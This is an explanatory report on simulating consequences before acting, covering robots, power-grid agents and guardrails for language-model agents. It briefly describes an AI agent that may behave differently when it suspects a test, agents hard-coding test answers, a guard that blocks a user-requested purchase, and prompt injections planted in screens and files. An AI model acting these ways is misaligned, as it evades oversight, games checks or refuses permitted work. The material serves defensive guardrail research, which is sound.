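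Their rule first compares how dangerous each of the robot's actions would be for the person. If all the actions are equally safe for the person, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the person in the least danger. In their example, standing still scores 0 for the robot on the danger scale but 10 for the person, who falls into the hole. The rule therefore selects moving into the person's path, which risks a low-speed collision and scores 4 for both.

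An engine that could only remove the worse options would not produce this behaviour reliably, because the controller might still pick the wrong one of those left. The researchers therefore also raised the value of actions that took the robot towards whoever was in danger. They say this was not strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster.

When the equipped robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. With the second robot present, it left its route, intercepted that robot and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run. The method relied on the second robot's reflex to turn away from obstacles, which carried it clear of the hole. A person looking at a phone might not turn away, so the result depends on an accurate model of how the other party will react.

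The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from equal distances. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The equipped robot had enough time to save one robot in every run. The videos showed that it often started towards one, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. When it did save one, it was largely by luck, because small differences in starting position or timing let the engine detect danger to one robot slightly earlier, and the equipped robot was already on its way when the second danger appeared.

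The dithering seems to come from two features that worked well in the corridor. First, the engine keeps nothing from one cycle to the next, which stops old errors from accumulating but also means that it gives no weight to a rescue already under way. Second, each rollout assumes that the robot will carry out its present choice for the full ten seconds. The engine could correctly predict that driving steadily to the left-hand robot would save it, and likewise for the right-hand one, while the real robot switched between them and saved neither.

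A small penalty for changing targets would probably have prevented most of the failures. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a fair reason not to rank one person above another, but a penalty for switching would only have made the robot stay with the target it had already chosen, without ranking the two.

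Later experiments used small humanoid NAO robots. Winfield reports that the equipped robot intercepted the other in all five runs of one test. In some versions it could first call out "danger!", and if the other replied that it had understood, the engine changed its model of that robot from irresponsible to responsible and did not intervene. The same simple method would work in the loading bay. If a robot sounds its horn and the forklift driver waves back, it has a much better idea of what he will do next, which no camera can measure.

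### Pedestrians hidden from a vehicle

Unlike the consequence engine, which had complete information about where everyone was, a vehicle in a city has its view blocked by buildings and parked vehicles. Even with reliable cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a car may fail to detect someone behind a corner or a bus. *Validation of a UAV-Based Digital Twin for VRU Safety in Urban Environments* proposes a twin that takes its data from a drone overhead and sends the car a warning. (A UAV is a drone, and VRU stands for vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.)

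The extra view could prevent a collision, as a hypothetical example shows. A car is turning at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus 6 m ahead. If the brakes respond after 0.3 s and slow the car at 7 m/s², it is still moving at about 16 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. If a warning arrives while the car is still 20 m away, the car can stop with gentle braking of about 2 m/s². An extra half-second of delay from the radio link raises the braking needed to only 2.6 m/s².

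The study compared the drone-fed warning with ordinary automatic emergency braking, which uses only the vehicle's own sensors, in a simulated turn where the pedestrian was out of view. The warning let the vehicle respond earlier and in a way that was easier to interpret. This is evidence that the idea can work in a case chosen to suit it, but the paper leaves a large set of simulated variations to future work. It does not establish how often the warning would help, or how often it would make a car brake for someone who was only waiting at the kerb. The corridor experiment is another reason to be cautious about results that come only from simulation.

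The design does address a weakness of the loading-bay robot, whose twin relies on the same cameras and so has the same blind spots. A twin with a separate view from above can reveal errors in the vehicle's picture of the scene. The drone and the car can still fail together, for example in heavy rain, but a single parked bus will no longer block both views.

### Power grids

Grid operators face a similar decision at a slower pace. If a power line carries more than its limit for too long, protective equipment disconnects it. Its current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, and this can end in a blackout. RTE, which runs France's transmission network, started Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests in which researchers train agents to prevent this on simulated grids. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the aim as developing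 methods that could eventually operate real networks.

The contests use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes the 2022 contest grid, which has 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 consumers and 7 storage units. Every five minutes the agent can adjust generators, charge or discharge storage, or change the connections inside a substation. Changing connections is often the cheapest way to fix an overload. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) shows a small grid in which high demand overloads one line. Splitting a substation into two nodes reroutes the power and ends the overload.

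Before it acts, the agent can call a function named simulate, which applies any candidate action to a forecast of the grid and returns the predicted result. Grid2Op's *Observation* documentation explains that human operators have forecasts when they make decisions, and the designers wanted the agents to have them too. In the first contest, the forecast combined the grid's last known layout with production and consumption figures read from files.

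The "real" grid in these contests is itself a simulation, so an agent with unrestricted access could try its actions on the system it was about to control. The designers later prevented this by reorganising the software so that the agent gets the forecast through its own observation of the grid and has no direct view of the environment. This keeps the forecast separate from the outcome, as it would be in a control room.

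The source code of an early version of Grid2Op shows how simulate worked at the time:

1. It copied the grid's present state, including the loads, the generators, the layout and the status of each line.
2. It replaced production and consumption with the forecast values.
3. It applied the candidate action and computed the new flows.
4. It returned the predicted state, a score, a list of any lines that had disconnected through overload, and whether the grid had collapsed.

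The grid agent uses the same loop as the robot. It simulates each candidate action once, and originally looked only one step ahead. *HUGO* (2024), which trained an agent on the 2022 grid, notes that the prediction has some margin of error. If clouds arrive earlier than forecast and solar output drops, the power flows will differ from those simulated when the agent chose its action.

Other events are missing from the forecast. In one of the 2020 contests, an adversary cut power lines almost at random to represent unforeseeable events. A forecast of production and consumption doesn't show which line the adversary will cut next, so an agent may choose an action that works well in simulation but leaves the grid in a state where losing one more line would make it collapse.

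The early version of simulate also did not check whether an action was allowed, and a note in the code listed forecast maintenance as still to be added. The developers explained that they left out the check because there is no single way to forecast which lines will be available, or what other actions someone will take, between the call and the moment being simulated. The agent's observation includes the time until each line's next planned outage, but an agent that consulted only simulate could still have missed an outage.

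Grid2Op also offers a separate tool, Simulator, that lets an agent chain several predictions to look further ahead, but it leaves out more. Storage units never run down, lines need no waiting time between actions, no adversary intervenes, and overloaded lines stay connected. The last simplification can hide a serious failure. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, are carrying 80 MW each. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. In a real grid both may then disconnect, cutting power to everything they supply, but in Simulator they carry 120% of their limit indefinitely. An agent that only checks whether every consumer still has power will miss the problem, so agents should treat any line loaded above 100% of its limit as a failure.

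Doing nothing is not a safe fallback in a power grid, because demand changes whether or not the agent acts. The 2022 contest gave a score of zero to an agent that never acted, and other agents earned points by keeping the grid running longer than it did. The loading-bay robot can usually stay where it is while it waits for a better option, but a grid agent whose gate blocked every action would score zero.

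The software for a 2023 contest added alerts, which an agent can raise on a power line if it expects that the grid would not survive an attack there. After an attack, the environment counts an alert as correct if the grid failed, and counts silence as correct if it survived. This checks the agent's forecast of its own failure, including failures from events that `simulate` leaves out. Alerts work only on the contest's "real" grid, not inside `simulate`.

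*RL2Grid* (2025) is a newer benchmark built on the same software. It standardises the tasks and adds a version in which agents must respect explicit safety constraints while pursuing their main objective. It makes agents easier to compare, but it still runs on simulated grids.

### What the simulations leave out

The corridor engine does not model other people's decisions. It assumes each robot will hold its course unless something gets in the way, and corrects for this by starting again every half second. This works in the experiment because the robots moved at no more than about 10 cm/s. Even two robots approaching head-on closed the gap by at most about 10 cm between updates, less than half the safety distance. The forklift in the loading bay covers 1.5 m in half a second. To get the same protection there, the builder would need much more frequent updates, a much larger safety distance,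 or a model of the driver that allows for changes of course.

Frequent restarts help less in the power grid, where an agent acts once every five minutes and a line can fail at any time in between, so the agent has to allow for failures before it acts. One way is to simulate each candidate action again with a different line missing each time. On the 2022 grid that means 186 extra simulations per candidate, or 1,860 for ten candidates. This covers the failure of any one line but not of two at once, and it does not estimate how likely each failure is.

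Neither remedy would help a car that has not detected the pedestrian behind the bus. She is missing from the starting state, so no rollout will include her, however many the car runs. The car could slow down at every bus in case someone is standing behind it, or it could get data from a sensor that has a view of the pedestrian, as the drone-fed twin does.

A builder can use these cases to decide how to handle an event missing from a new twin. If the event develops slowly compared with the update cycle, restarting the simulation often may be enough. If it is sudden but the builder can list the possibilities, the twin can simulate them in advance. If the twin has no data about the hazard, more computing will not reveal it.

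All of these tests used substitutes for the people or equipment at risk. Small robots replaced pedestrians in the corridor, and the drone and grid studies were run in simulation. None measured injuries, crashes or blackouts in everyday service, so they provide no estimate of how much harm a pre-action check prevents in practice.

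## Simulating before acting in software agents

A software agent acts through commands, mouse clicks and requests to other programs. The effect of a command depends on how other people wrote and configured the programs it touches, so no formula gives that effect the way speed and friction give a forklift's stopping distance. However, a builder can copy software and run the copy.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent needed to look ahead. The agent has to get a Python project running, but the project needs a different version of Python from the one on the computer. A careful engineer would install that version in a separate environment for the project. The instructions do not mention this, so the agent changes the version that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but the computer's package manager and some critical services relied on the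 old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

A check that considered only the command and the current screen would probably approve this upgrade as routine. There are three ways to assess its consequences beforehand. A language model can predict the result from what it has learned about Python. A much smaller model, trained on records of earlier agents, can compress the run so far into a set of numbers and use them to estimate how close the agent is to causing harm. Or the agent can perform the upgrade on a copy of the computer and see what breaks.

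### Asking a language model

SafePred takes the first approach. It is a guardrail, the usual name for a gate around a language-model agent. It checks agents that operate a desktop or web browser, and uses a second language model as its world model. Its procedure has seven steps.

1. Collect the rules. A language model reads the organisation's safety documents, extracts what they require or forbid, and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the task.
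2. Describe the situation. The world model receives the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps, the candidate action, and a text outline of the buttons and fields on the screen.
3. Make a short-term prediction. The world model describes what will change on the screen immediately after the action.
4. Make a long-term prediction. It describes whether the action will advance or stall the task, create an obstacle that is hard to undo, or lead away from the goal.
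5. List the violated rules. The world model names each rule that the action would break and explains why. SafePred converts the list into a risk score.
6. Apply a threshold. The agent may carry out a candidate whose score is no higher than the limit.
7. Regenerate. If no candidate passes, the world model writes advice on what would go wrong and what to try instead. The agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

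In the Python case, step 3 would show nothing worse than a new version number, so the warning would have to come from step 4.

In one published example, a user asks the agent to indent nine lines of a file, but someone has planted a message on the screen that tells it to stop immediately. When the agent is about to give up, the world model predicts that this would end the task with nothing done, lists two broken rules and gives a risk score of 0.8. It then recommends ignoring the message, selecting the lines and pressing the tab key.

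The world model makes its long-term prediction without working out the steps in between, so the prediction is not a rollout. Chen, Liao and colleagues avoided multi-step prediction because, they argue, it drifts away from the real screens and an attacker can interfere at any stage. This seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can inspect the chain of events behind a warning. The score reflects which rules an action would break. It is not a pre-action risk estimate in the strict sense, because a score of 0.8 does not mean that such actions cause harm 80% of the time. The published algorithm has no fallback action for when every attempt fails, so a builder would need to add one.

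A language model can predict harms that people have often written about, such as those from changing a computer's main Python version, and explain them in words that the agent can use. But suppose a former employee wrote a backup script for the computer, and the script runs only on the old version. If the script appears neither on the screen nor in the recent steps, the model can at best guess that something like it exists.

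### SafePred's results

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. They used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm. Some of these contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or file to redirect the agent. In the others, the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. WASP has 84 web tasks, all with prompt injections. The agent, GPT-4o, proposed one candidate action at a time, and the larger Qwen3-Max served as the world model.

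| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules placed in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

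HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, checks each action against written rules and gives feedback, but makes no forecast. SafePred did better than HarmonyGuard on all four measures. The gain in completed tasks is unusual, because a gate that only blocks actions tends to reduce the number of tasks completed. The two sets of written instructions also reduced that number on both benchmarks.

These scores come from SafePred's own developers. The results for DreamGuard, JANUS, SafeMCP, SeerGuard and the incident-response system described below are also self-reported, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. A language model also judged whether each run had followed the rules. More importantly, the researchers took the rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so SafePred was given roughly what the tests would check. HarmonyGuard used written rules too, which makes the comparison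 fairer, but a company working from its own incomplete safety documents should not expect 99%.

The evidence is weakest for the long-term risks that motivated the system. The researchers classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term, including ones where an agent might store a password in plain text or hard-code the answer to a test. Without any guardrail, the agent followed the rules in 41 of the 44. Both SafePred and the general safety instructions raised this to 44, but with the instructions the agent completed only one of the long-term tasks. With SafePred, the number of completed tasks rose from 12 to 24 among the other 56 tasks, while the overall totals imply a rise from 10 to 11 among the long-term ones.

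The researchers also had several guardrails label individual steps from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and a third system, which only classifies text against a policy, 89.4%. The third system raised false alarms on 2.5% of safe steps, compared with 4.5% for SafePred. If forecasting improved detection by only about one percentage point, much of SafePred's advantage in full runs may come from the advice it gives after rejecting an action.

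SafePred's checks made runs on OS-Harm take about three times as long as runs without a guardrail and use nearly twice as much text. The researchers trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, to reduce this overhead. It followed the rules in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks, but it was trained on 1,575 examples collected on OS-Harm itself, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

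### What a forecast adds

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the value of the forecast more directly. They trained a guard to write a short summary of what would follow a partial run and then to judge the run using that summary. In some tests they withheld the summary, and in others they replaced it with a summary of what actually happened next. A guard in real use could not have the summary of actual events, but testing with it shows how much a perfect forecast would help. The table gives the share of runs in which an attack or other unsafe behaviour succeeded.

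| What the guard had | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Guard without a forecast | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Guard with its own forecast | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Guard with the true continuation | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

LPS-Bench tests long plans, where early steps can cause trouble much later. The guard removed most of the failures even without a forecast. Adding its own forecast halved the remainder, and a perfect forecast would have removed only a little more, leaving 5.3% that came from errors of judgement rather than prediction. Comparing the guard with and without its own forecast may somewhat overstate the forecast's benefit, because the guard had learned to judge using a summary and may have done badly without one for that reason. But a version that never learned to forecast did even worse, at 21.1% on LPS-Bench.

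*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) moves the check earlier in the loop. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software, and SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies those tools. When an agent requests an action, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and removes tools that would be dangerous there before the agent chooses again. For instance, if an agent has gained administrator access, SafeMCP might hide the command that turns off the firewall, leaving the agent to open only the port it needs. As a backup, it blocks any request whose predicted result is unsafe.

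On a benchmark with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness from 0.25 to 0.22. However, removing a tool also rules out its harmless uses. In theory, SafeMCP should allow only actions that have no chance of leading to an unsafe state, a standard under which the loading-bay robot could never cross.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies forecasting to agents that operate a phone. It first rejects requests that are plainly malicious. Then, before each tap, it predicts the next screen and describes it in words, because drawing the screen would take far more computing and add little to the safety judgement. SeerGuard raised one phone agent's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596.

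Such a guard depends heavily on which outcomes its developers consider harmful. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, the user asks to buy a white T-shirt and the agent taps the checkout button. The example correctly predicts that the payment page will open, but it labels the tap unsafe as an unauthorised payment, even though the user requested the purchase and opening the page does not pay for anything. A guard trained on many such examples could predict outcomes accurately and still block ordinary purchases.

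### Predicting in a compact learned state

Before each action, a language model has to read the record of the run and write out its forecast, which can take several seconds. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing out the forecast. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data, so a guard needs some memory of earlier actions.

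DreamGuard keeps this memory in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. A language model converts the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers, without writing any text. A small network combines these with the recurrent state and predicts the state after the action. DreamGuard does not have to reread the whole run at each step, because the state already holds the memory of earlier steps.

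From the predicted state, DreamGuard calculates two scores. The immediate score covers harm that the proposed action would cause by itself. The accumulated score covers the danger that has built up over the run. To train the second score, the researchers gave each earlier step a target that depends on how soon the harmful one follows:

target = exp(−(n − 1) / 1.5)

where n is the number of steps until the harm, from 1 to 3. Steps further back get zero, and the harmful step itself gets 1. Creating the public link therefore has a target of 1. If the agent moved the file one step before that, the move also has a target of 1, and finding the file, two steps before, has 0.51.

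With these targets, the accumulated score is hard to read as a probability. A score of about 0.5 could mean that harm is almost certain two steps from now, or that there is an even chance of harm at the next step. A builder might want to respond differently in the two cases.

DreamGuard smooths the accumulated score in two ways, with a running average that gives more weight to recent steps and a plain average over the last few steps. It then combines both with the immediate score:

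S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂e)(1 − w₃m)

Here h is the immediate score, e and m are the two averages, and the w's are weights. If all the weights are 1 and the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.62. This formula would give the probability that at least one of three independent events occurs. However, the two averages are far from independent because they come from the same series of scores, so the formula partly counts the same evidence twice. The result can still be useful for ranking actions by danger.

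The gate then blocks the action if the immediate score reaches a first limit. Otherwise, it holds the action if the combined score reaches a second limit, and lets it pass if neither limit is reached. A hold also stops the action from running, but it is meant for weaker or accumulated evidence and triggers a cautious response. The researchers set both limits from runs known to be safe, using a statistical method called conformal calibration.

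### DreamGuard's results

DreamGuard averaged 25 ms per call on a high-end graphics processor. In the same tests, SafePred took 7 to 19 s. A robot arm or a trading program might be able to wait 25 ms before every action, but probably not 10 s.

Lin and colleagues then placed each guardrail between a live agent, GPT-5.1, and a set of mock tools, which return invented results without taking any real action. They tested 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless. The safety rate is the share of unsafe cases a system handled correctly, and utility is the share of harmless cases it handled correctly.

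| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled correctly (of 48) | Harmless cases handled correctly (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard raised the safety rate from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92%, while utility fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. This is a large gain in safety for a small loss of utility, though 13 of the 48 unsafe cases still got through. DreamGuard's lead over the next best system, TS-Guard, is much less certain. TS-Guard checks each step without forecasting, yet it had the same utility and handled only three fewer unsafe cases, so another sample of 48 could easily reverse their order.

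SafePred also scored far below what its own developers reported. Lin and colleagues used different tasks, and they were testing a competitor, so their figure is not neutral either. Still, the gap suggests that a guardrail's score depends heavily on the test and how the testers set it up.

DreamGuard's performance on recorded runs varied in a similar way. The researchers trained it and set its limits on the SafetyDrift benchmark. On new runs from that benchmark, it raised an alarm in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same limits, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. The researchers suggest adjusting the limits with some data from each new setting, and builders should treat this as necessary.

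The forecast itself appears to help. When the researchers scored the current state instead of the predicted one, false alarms on a third benchmark rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the share of unsafe runs caught stayed about the same.

A compact learned state can show that a run resembles earlier ones that ended badly, even if no single action looks suspicious, but not what will go wrong. DreamGuard could flag the Python upgrade if it had learned to recognise similar changes, but the agent would receive only a decision and some scores, with no hint that a separate environment would solve the problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose that future versions suggest a safer action.

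### Running the action in a copy

The third method is to try the action on a copy of the computer instead of forecasting its effects. If the agent upgrades Python on the copy, the old backup script will fail there just as it would on the original. The trial can reveal this problem even if nobody knew about it beforehand, but only if someone runs the script. If the trial ends as soon as the project works, nobody will notice the broken backup. A useful trial therefore includes checks after the action, such as starting the main services, installing a small program and running the scheduled jobs.

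Gao and colleagues use the working replica in their incident-response system both to test repairs and to estimate how likely attacks are to spread between servers. The fast simulation that chooses which server to recover next uses these estimates. A language model reads the security alerts and guesses the attacker's methods ten times, and the system keeps those that appear in more than half of the guesses. It then tries them repeatedly between connected machines in the replica. For example, if a step from one server to another succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, the simulation would give it a probability of about 70%.

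The simulation compares orders in which to repair servers. Five servers can be repaired in 120 orders, which a computer can check easily, but 20 servers have more than two quintillion. The system therefore considers only rearrangements of its previous order. For each one, it samples possible states of the network, simulates how the attack might spread, and calculates a penalty for leaving important servers waiting. It then picks the first server to repair from the order with the lowest average penalty.

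As a simplification, the planner treats the state of each server as independent of the others when it estimates which ones the attacker controls. If an attacker usually reaches server B through server A, evidence that A is compromised should raise suspicion about B, but the planner's estimate does not account for this.

A language model proposes several repair commands for the chosen server and predicts how recovery might proceed through its remaining stages after each one. The six stages are containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, fixing the weakness and restoring service. The replica supplies each command's running time, and the system rules out any command that fails there by assigning it an infinite cost. The system then runs the best candidate in the replica, uses the result to update its estimate of the server's state, and plans the next command.

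The testbed was a small office network built from software containers, which behave much like separate computers. It had five servers, including a file server and two web servers, plus a gateway and a client machine that launched the attacks. The attacks compromised three servers in one scenario, four in another and all five in the third. Gao and colleagues compared their system, whose language model has 14 billion parameters, with four much larger models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. All five models received the same order of repair, so this first comparison concerned only the commands.

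Across 50 runs per scenario, the system fully recovered the network about 90% of the time, while the larger models did so less than 75% of the time. Its repairs also took 15.1% less time on average. Two earlier response methods recovered the network in 50–65% of runs. One of these, LLM-IR, predicts the effects of commands with a language model but does not test them in the replica, so its lower score is some evidence that trials help. In a second comparison, where every method had to choose its own order of repair, the system's recovery times were less than half those of the two earlier methods, which suggests that the simulation also helped.

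Both comparisons ran inside the replica, so the system could test a command in the same environment where it would later be scored. A similar arrangement made Blum and colleagues' engine look better in simulation than it otherwise would have. A replica made of real software should match its original more closely than a simple physics simulator does, but the experiment did not measure how much more closely. A live network would also have employees using it and an attacker who might react to the repairs.

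The reported times leave out planning, the language model's running time and the trials, which favours the system over methods that do less checking. Forensic work on a server can take several hours, and testing it in the replica first may take about as long again, because the replica runs real software at normal speed. There may not be enough time for this test if an attack is still spreading.

### Services that no copy contains

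Even a perfect copy of an organisation's computers leaves out the services that other companies run for it, such as payments, email and advertising. Those companies will not share the software and data behind the services, and the copy also lacks the other customers who affect how the services behave. Suppose an agent wants to correct the spelling of 4,000 customer names, and each correction triggers a message through an outside email company. A trial can handle those messages in three ways, each with a drawback.

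- The builder can replace the email service with a stand-in that answers "accepted" every time. The trial will look clean, since the stand-in only returns what its builder expected. The real company might suspend the account for sending 4,000 messages in a minute.
- Some companies offer a test version of their service. It shows whether the requests have the right form, but it may have different limits and will not contain the organisation's real account history.
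- The trial can use the real service. The answer will be accurate, but 4,000 customers will receive a message about a change that has not happened.

A stand-in should at least record every request. Someone who sees 4,000 outgoing emails in the log can recognise the problem without knowing how the email company would respond. The gate could also treat any request to a missing service as an unknown and hold it for a person to review, instead of counting the stand-in's answer as evidence of safety.

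A language model may do better than a copy in this situation, because it may have learned that email companies limit bulk messages, but the copy does better in the backup script's case. A builder who has the resources for both could therefore run the action in a sandbox and use the language model to predict only the effects on outside services.

### Keeping the trial isolated

A rehearsal that can reach live systems can have real effects. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

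The same mistake is possible in a twin that seems to contain only physics. Suppose the loading-bay robot's software reports "crate delivered" to the warehouse's stock system at the end of each crossing. The twin correctly runs an exact copy of that software. If the builder forgets to redirect the twin's messages away from the real stock system, simulating ten candidates with 200 rollouts each will send up to 2,000 false delivery reports before the robot has moved, and the stock system may send the lorry away.

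Gao and colleagues suggest building a replica by copying the affected machines into a private cloud. This is quick and accurate, but a full copy includes saved passwords and access keys that still work on the live systems. After an attack, it may also include the attacker's software. The builder should replace the keys with dummy ones before turning the copy on, and should block all outgoing connections except those to listed stand-in services. The block has to be outside the machines the agent controls, because an agent with administrator access inside the copy could otherwise change it, deliberately or by accident.

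Before giving the agent access, the builder can test the isolation by sending a harmless request to a live address that the organisation owns. The request should fail, and the attempt should appear in the log. The test is worth repeating after every change to the network, since a new connection may open a route to live systems.

Isolating the copy reduces its fidelity, because the trial cannot show how the connections that the builder cut would really behave. Isolation may also make the copy easier to recognise, which matters if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. For actions that are hard to reverse, an isolated trial still seems better than a more accurate one that might itself do the damage.

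## From simulated runs to a risk estimate in the time available

A twin can run the same candidate many times from the same starting state, each time with a different guess about what the forklift driver will do and how slippery the floor is. Monte Carlo estimation draws these uncertain quantities at random for each rollout and counts how often harm follows:

estimated risk = harmful runs / all runs

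For the crossing with 3 collisions in 200 runs, this gave 1.5%. Another 200 runs would probably give a different count, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the estimated risk and n is the number of runs. In this case, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, more than half of the estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. If the robot's limit is 1%, these runs do not show whether the crossing's risk is below it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and more runs do not reduce the model discrepancy.

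If harms differ in severity, the twin can score each run and average the scores. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, and it can be very large. Suppose a dropped crate scores 1 and a collision with a person scores 1,000. If 200 runs contain ten dropped crates and one collision, the average severity is 5.05, with a standard error of about 5. Without the collision, the average would have been 0.05. A builder may therefore prefer to report a separate probability for each kind of harm, so readers can see that the collision figure depends on one run.

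### When no run ends in harm

The standard error formula fails for the safest candidates. If none of the 200 runs ends in harm, p is 0 and so is the standard error, which would suggest that the crossing is certainly safe. An upper bound is more informative. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

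(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n harmless runs, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 1.5% after 200 harmless runs and 0.1% after 3,000.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the trial looked for side effects. The same questions apply to rollouts. A twin that records only collisions will report no harm if the robot forces a worker to jump off the loading ramp, and one with a five-second horizon will miss anything that happens in the second half of the crossing.

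Small samples can make a risk estimate too low or too high. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeated a 4,000-sample simulation 30 times for a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. In 29 repetitions nothing failed, so the estimated risk was zero. The other had one failure, which gives an estimate of 1 in 4,000, or about 17 times the true value. For the 29 repetitions without failures, the rule of three would have given a loose but correct upper bound of 0.075%.

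### The price of precision

For a rare harm, the standard error matters mainly in relation to the risk itself. An error of 0.1 percentage points is 2% of a 5% risk but ten times a 0.01% risk. Dividing the standard error by the risk p gives the relative error, √((1 − p) / (np)), where n is the number of runs. When p is small, a relative error of 10% requires about 100/p runs. This is enough to produce about 100 harmful runs on average, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

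*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the same rule in powers of ten, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 taking a million samples to estimate. Plain sampling soon becomes impractical for rarer events and stricter standards. According to *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), which concerns failing radio links, estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 5%, with 95% confidence, takes 1.54 trillion samples.

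A gate often needs less precision than this, because it only has to determine whether a candidate's risk is above or below the limit. If the limit is 1%, a crossing with a true risk of 0.01% will probably get through 300 runs without harm, which is enough for a bound of 1%. A crossing with a true risk of 0.9% needs about 36,000 runs to reduce the standard error to half the distance between its risk and the limit. It may be sensible to reject such a borderline candidate without finding out whether it is below the limit, particularly if another candidate is clearly safe.

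This suggests letting the results determine when to stop. The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reports that several fields stop sampling once the relative error is small enough. The relative error is undefined until at least one run ends in harm, so a gate also needs a maximum number of runs, which the deadline usually sets.

### The loading-bay budget

Suppose one rollout of a ten-second crossing takes 10 ms, and the robot can use 100 workers (processors that each run one rollout at a time). Each worker completes 100 rollouts a second, so together they complete 10,000 a second. The robot divides these equally among its ten candidates.

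| Time available | Runs per candidate | 95% upper bound on the risk if no run ends in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | 3% |
| 0.5 s | 500 | 0.6% |
| 3 s | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 s | 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 for every candidate therefore takes 300,000 runs and 30 s, during which a forklift moving at 3 m/s could travel 90 m. If the robot has to decide within half a second, the lowest bound it can get is 0.6%. The crossing may be far safer than that, but the rollouts can't rule out a 0.6% risk, which at 100 crossings a day would mean a collision about every two days.

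Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% would take a million runs per candidate, or nearly 17 minutes for all ten.

In practice, the simulated runs can't use the whole half second because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the parts of a twin share one computing budget. If finding the forklift in the camera picture and sending its position take 0.2 s, the robot has time for only 300 runs per candidate, and the bound rises to 1%.

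### How fast the simulator must be

The same arithmetic gives a general requirement. The twin has to simulate every candidate, several times, over the whole horizon, before the deadline:

required speed = (candidates × rollouts per candidate × horizon) / time available

The result is a multiple of real time. The consequence engine runs one rollout for each of its 30 candidates, so it needs 30 × 1 × 10 / 0.5 = 600 times real time, which its simulator achieved. With 300 rollouts per candidate, enough for a bound of 1%, it would need 180,000 times real time. The loading-bay robot runs 500 rollouts for each of ten candidates, so it needs 100,000 times real time, which it achieves with 100 workers each running at 1,000 times real time.

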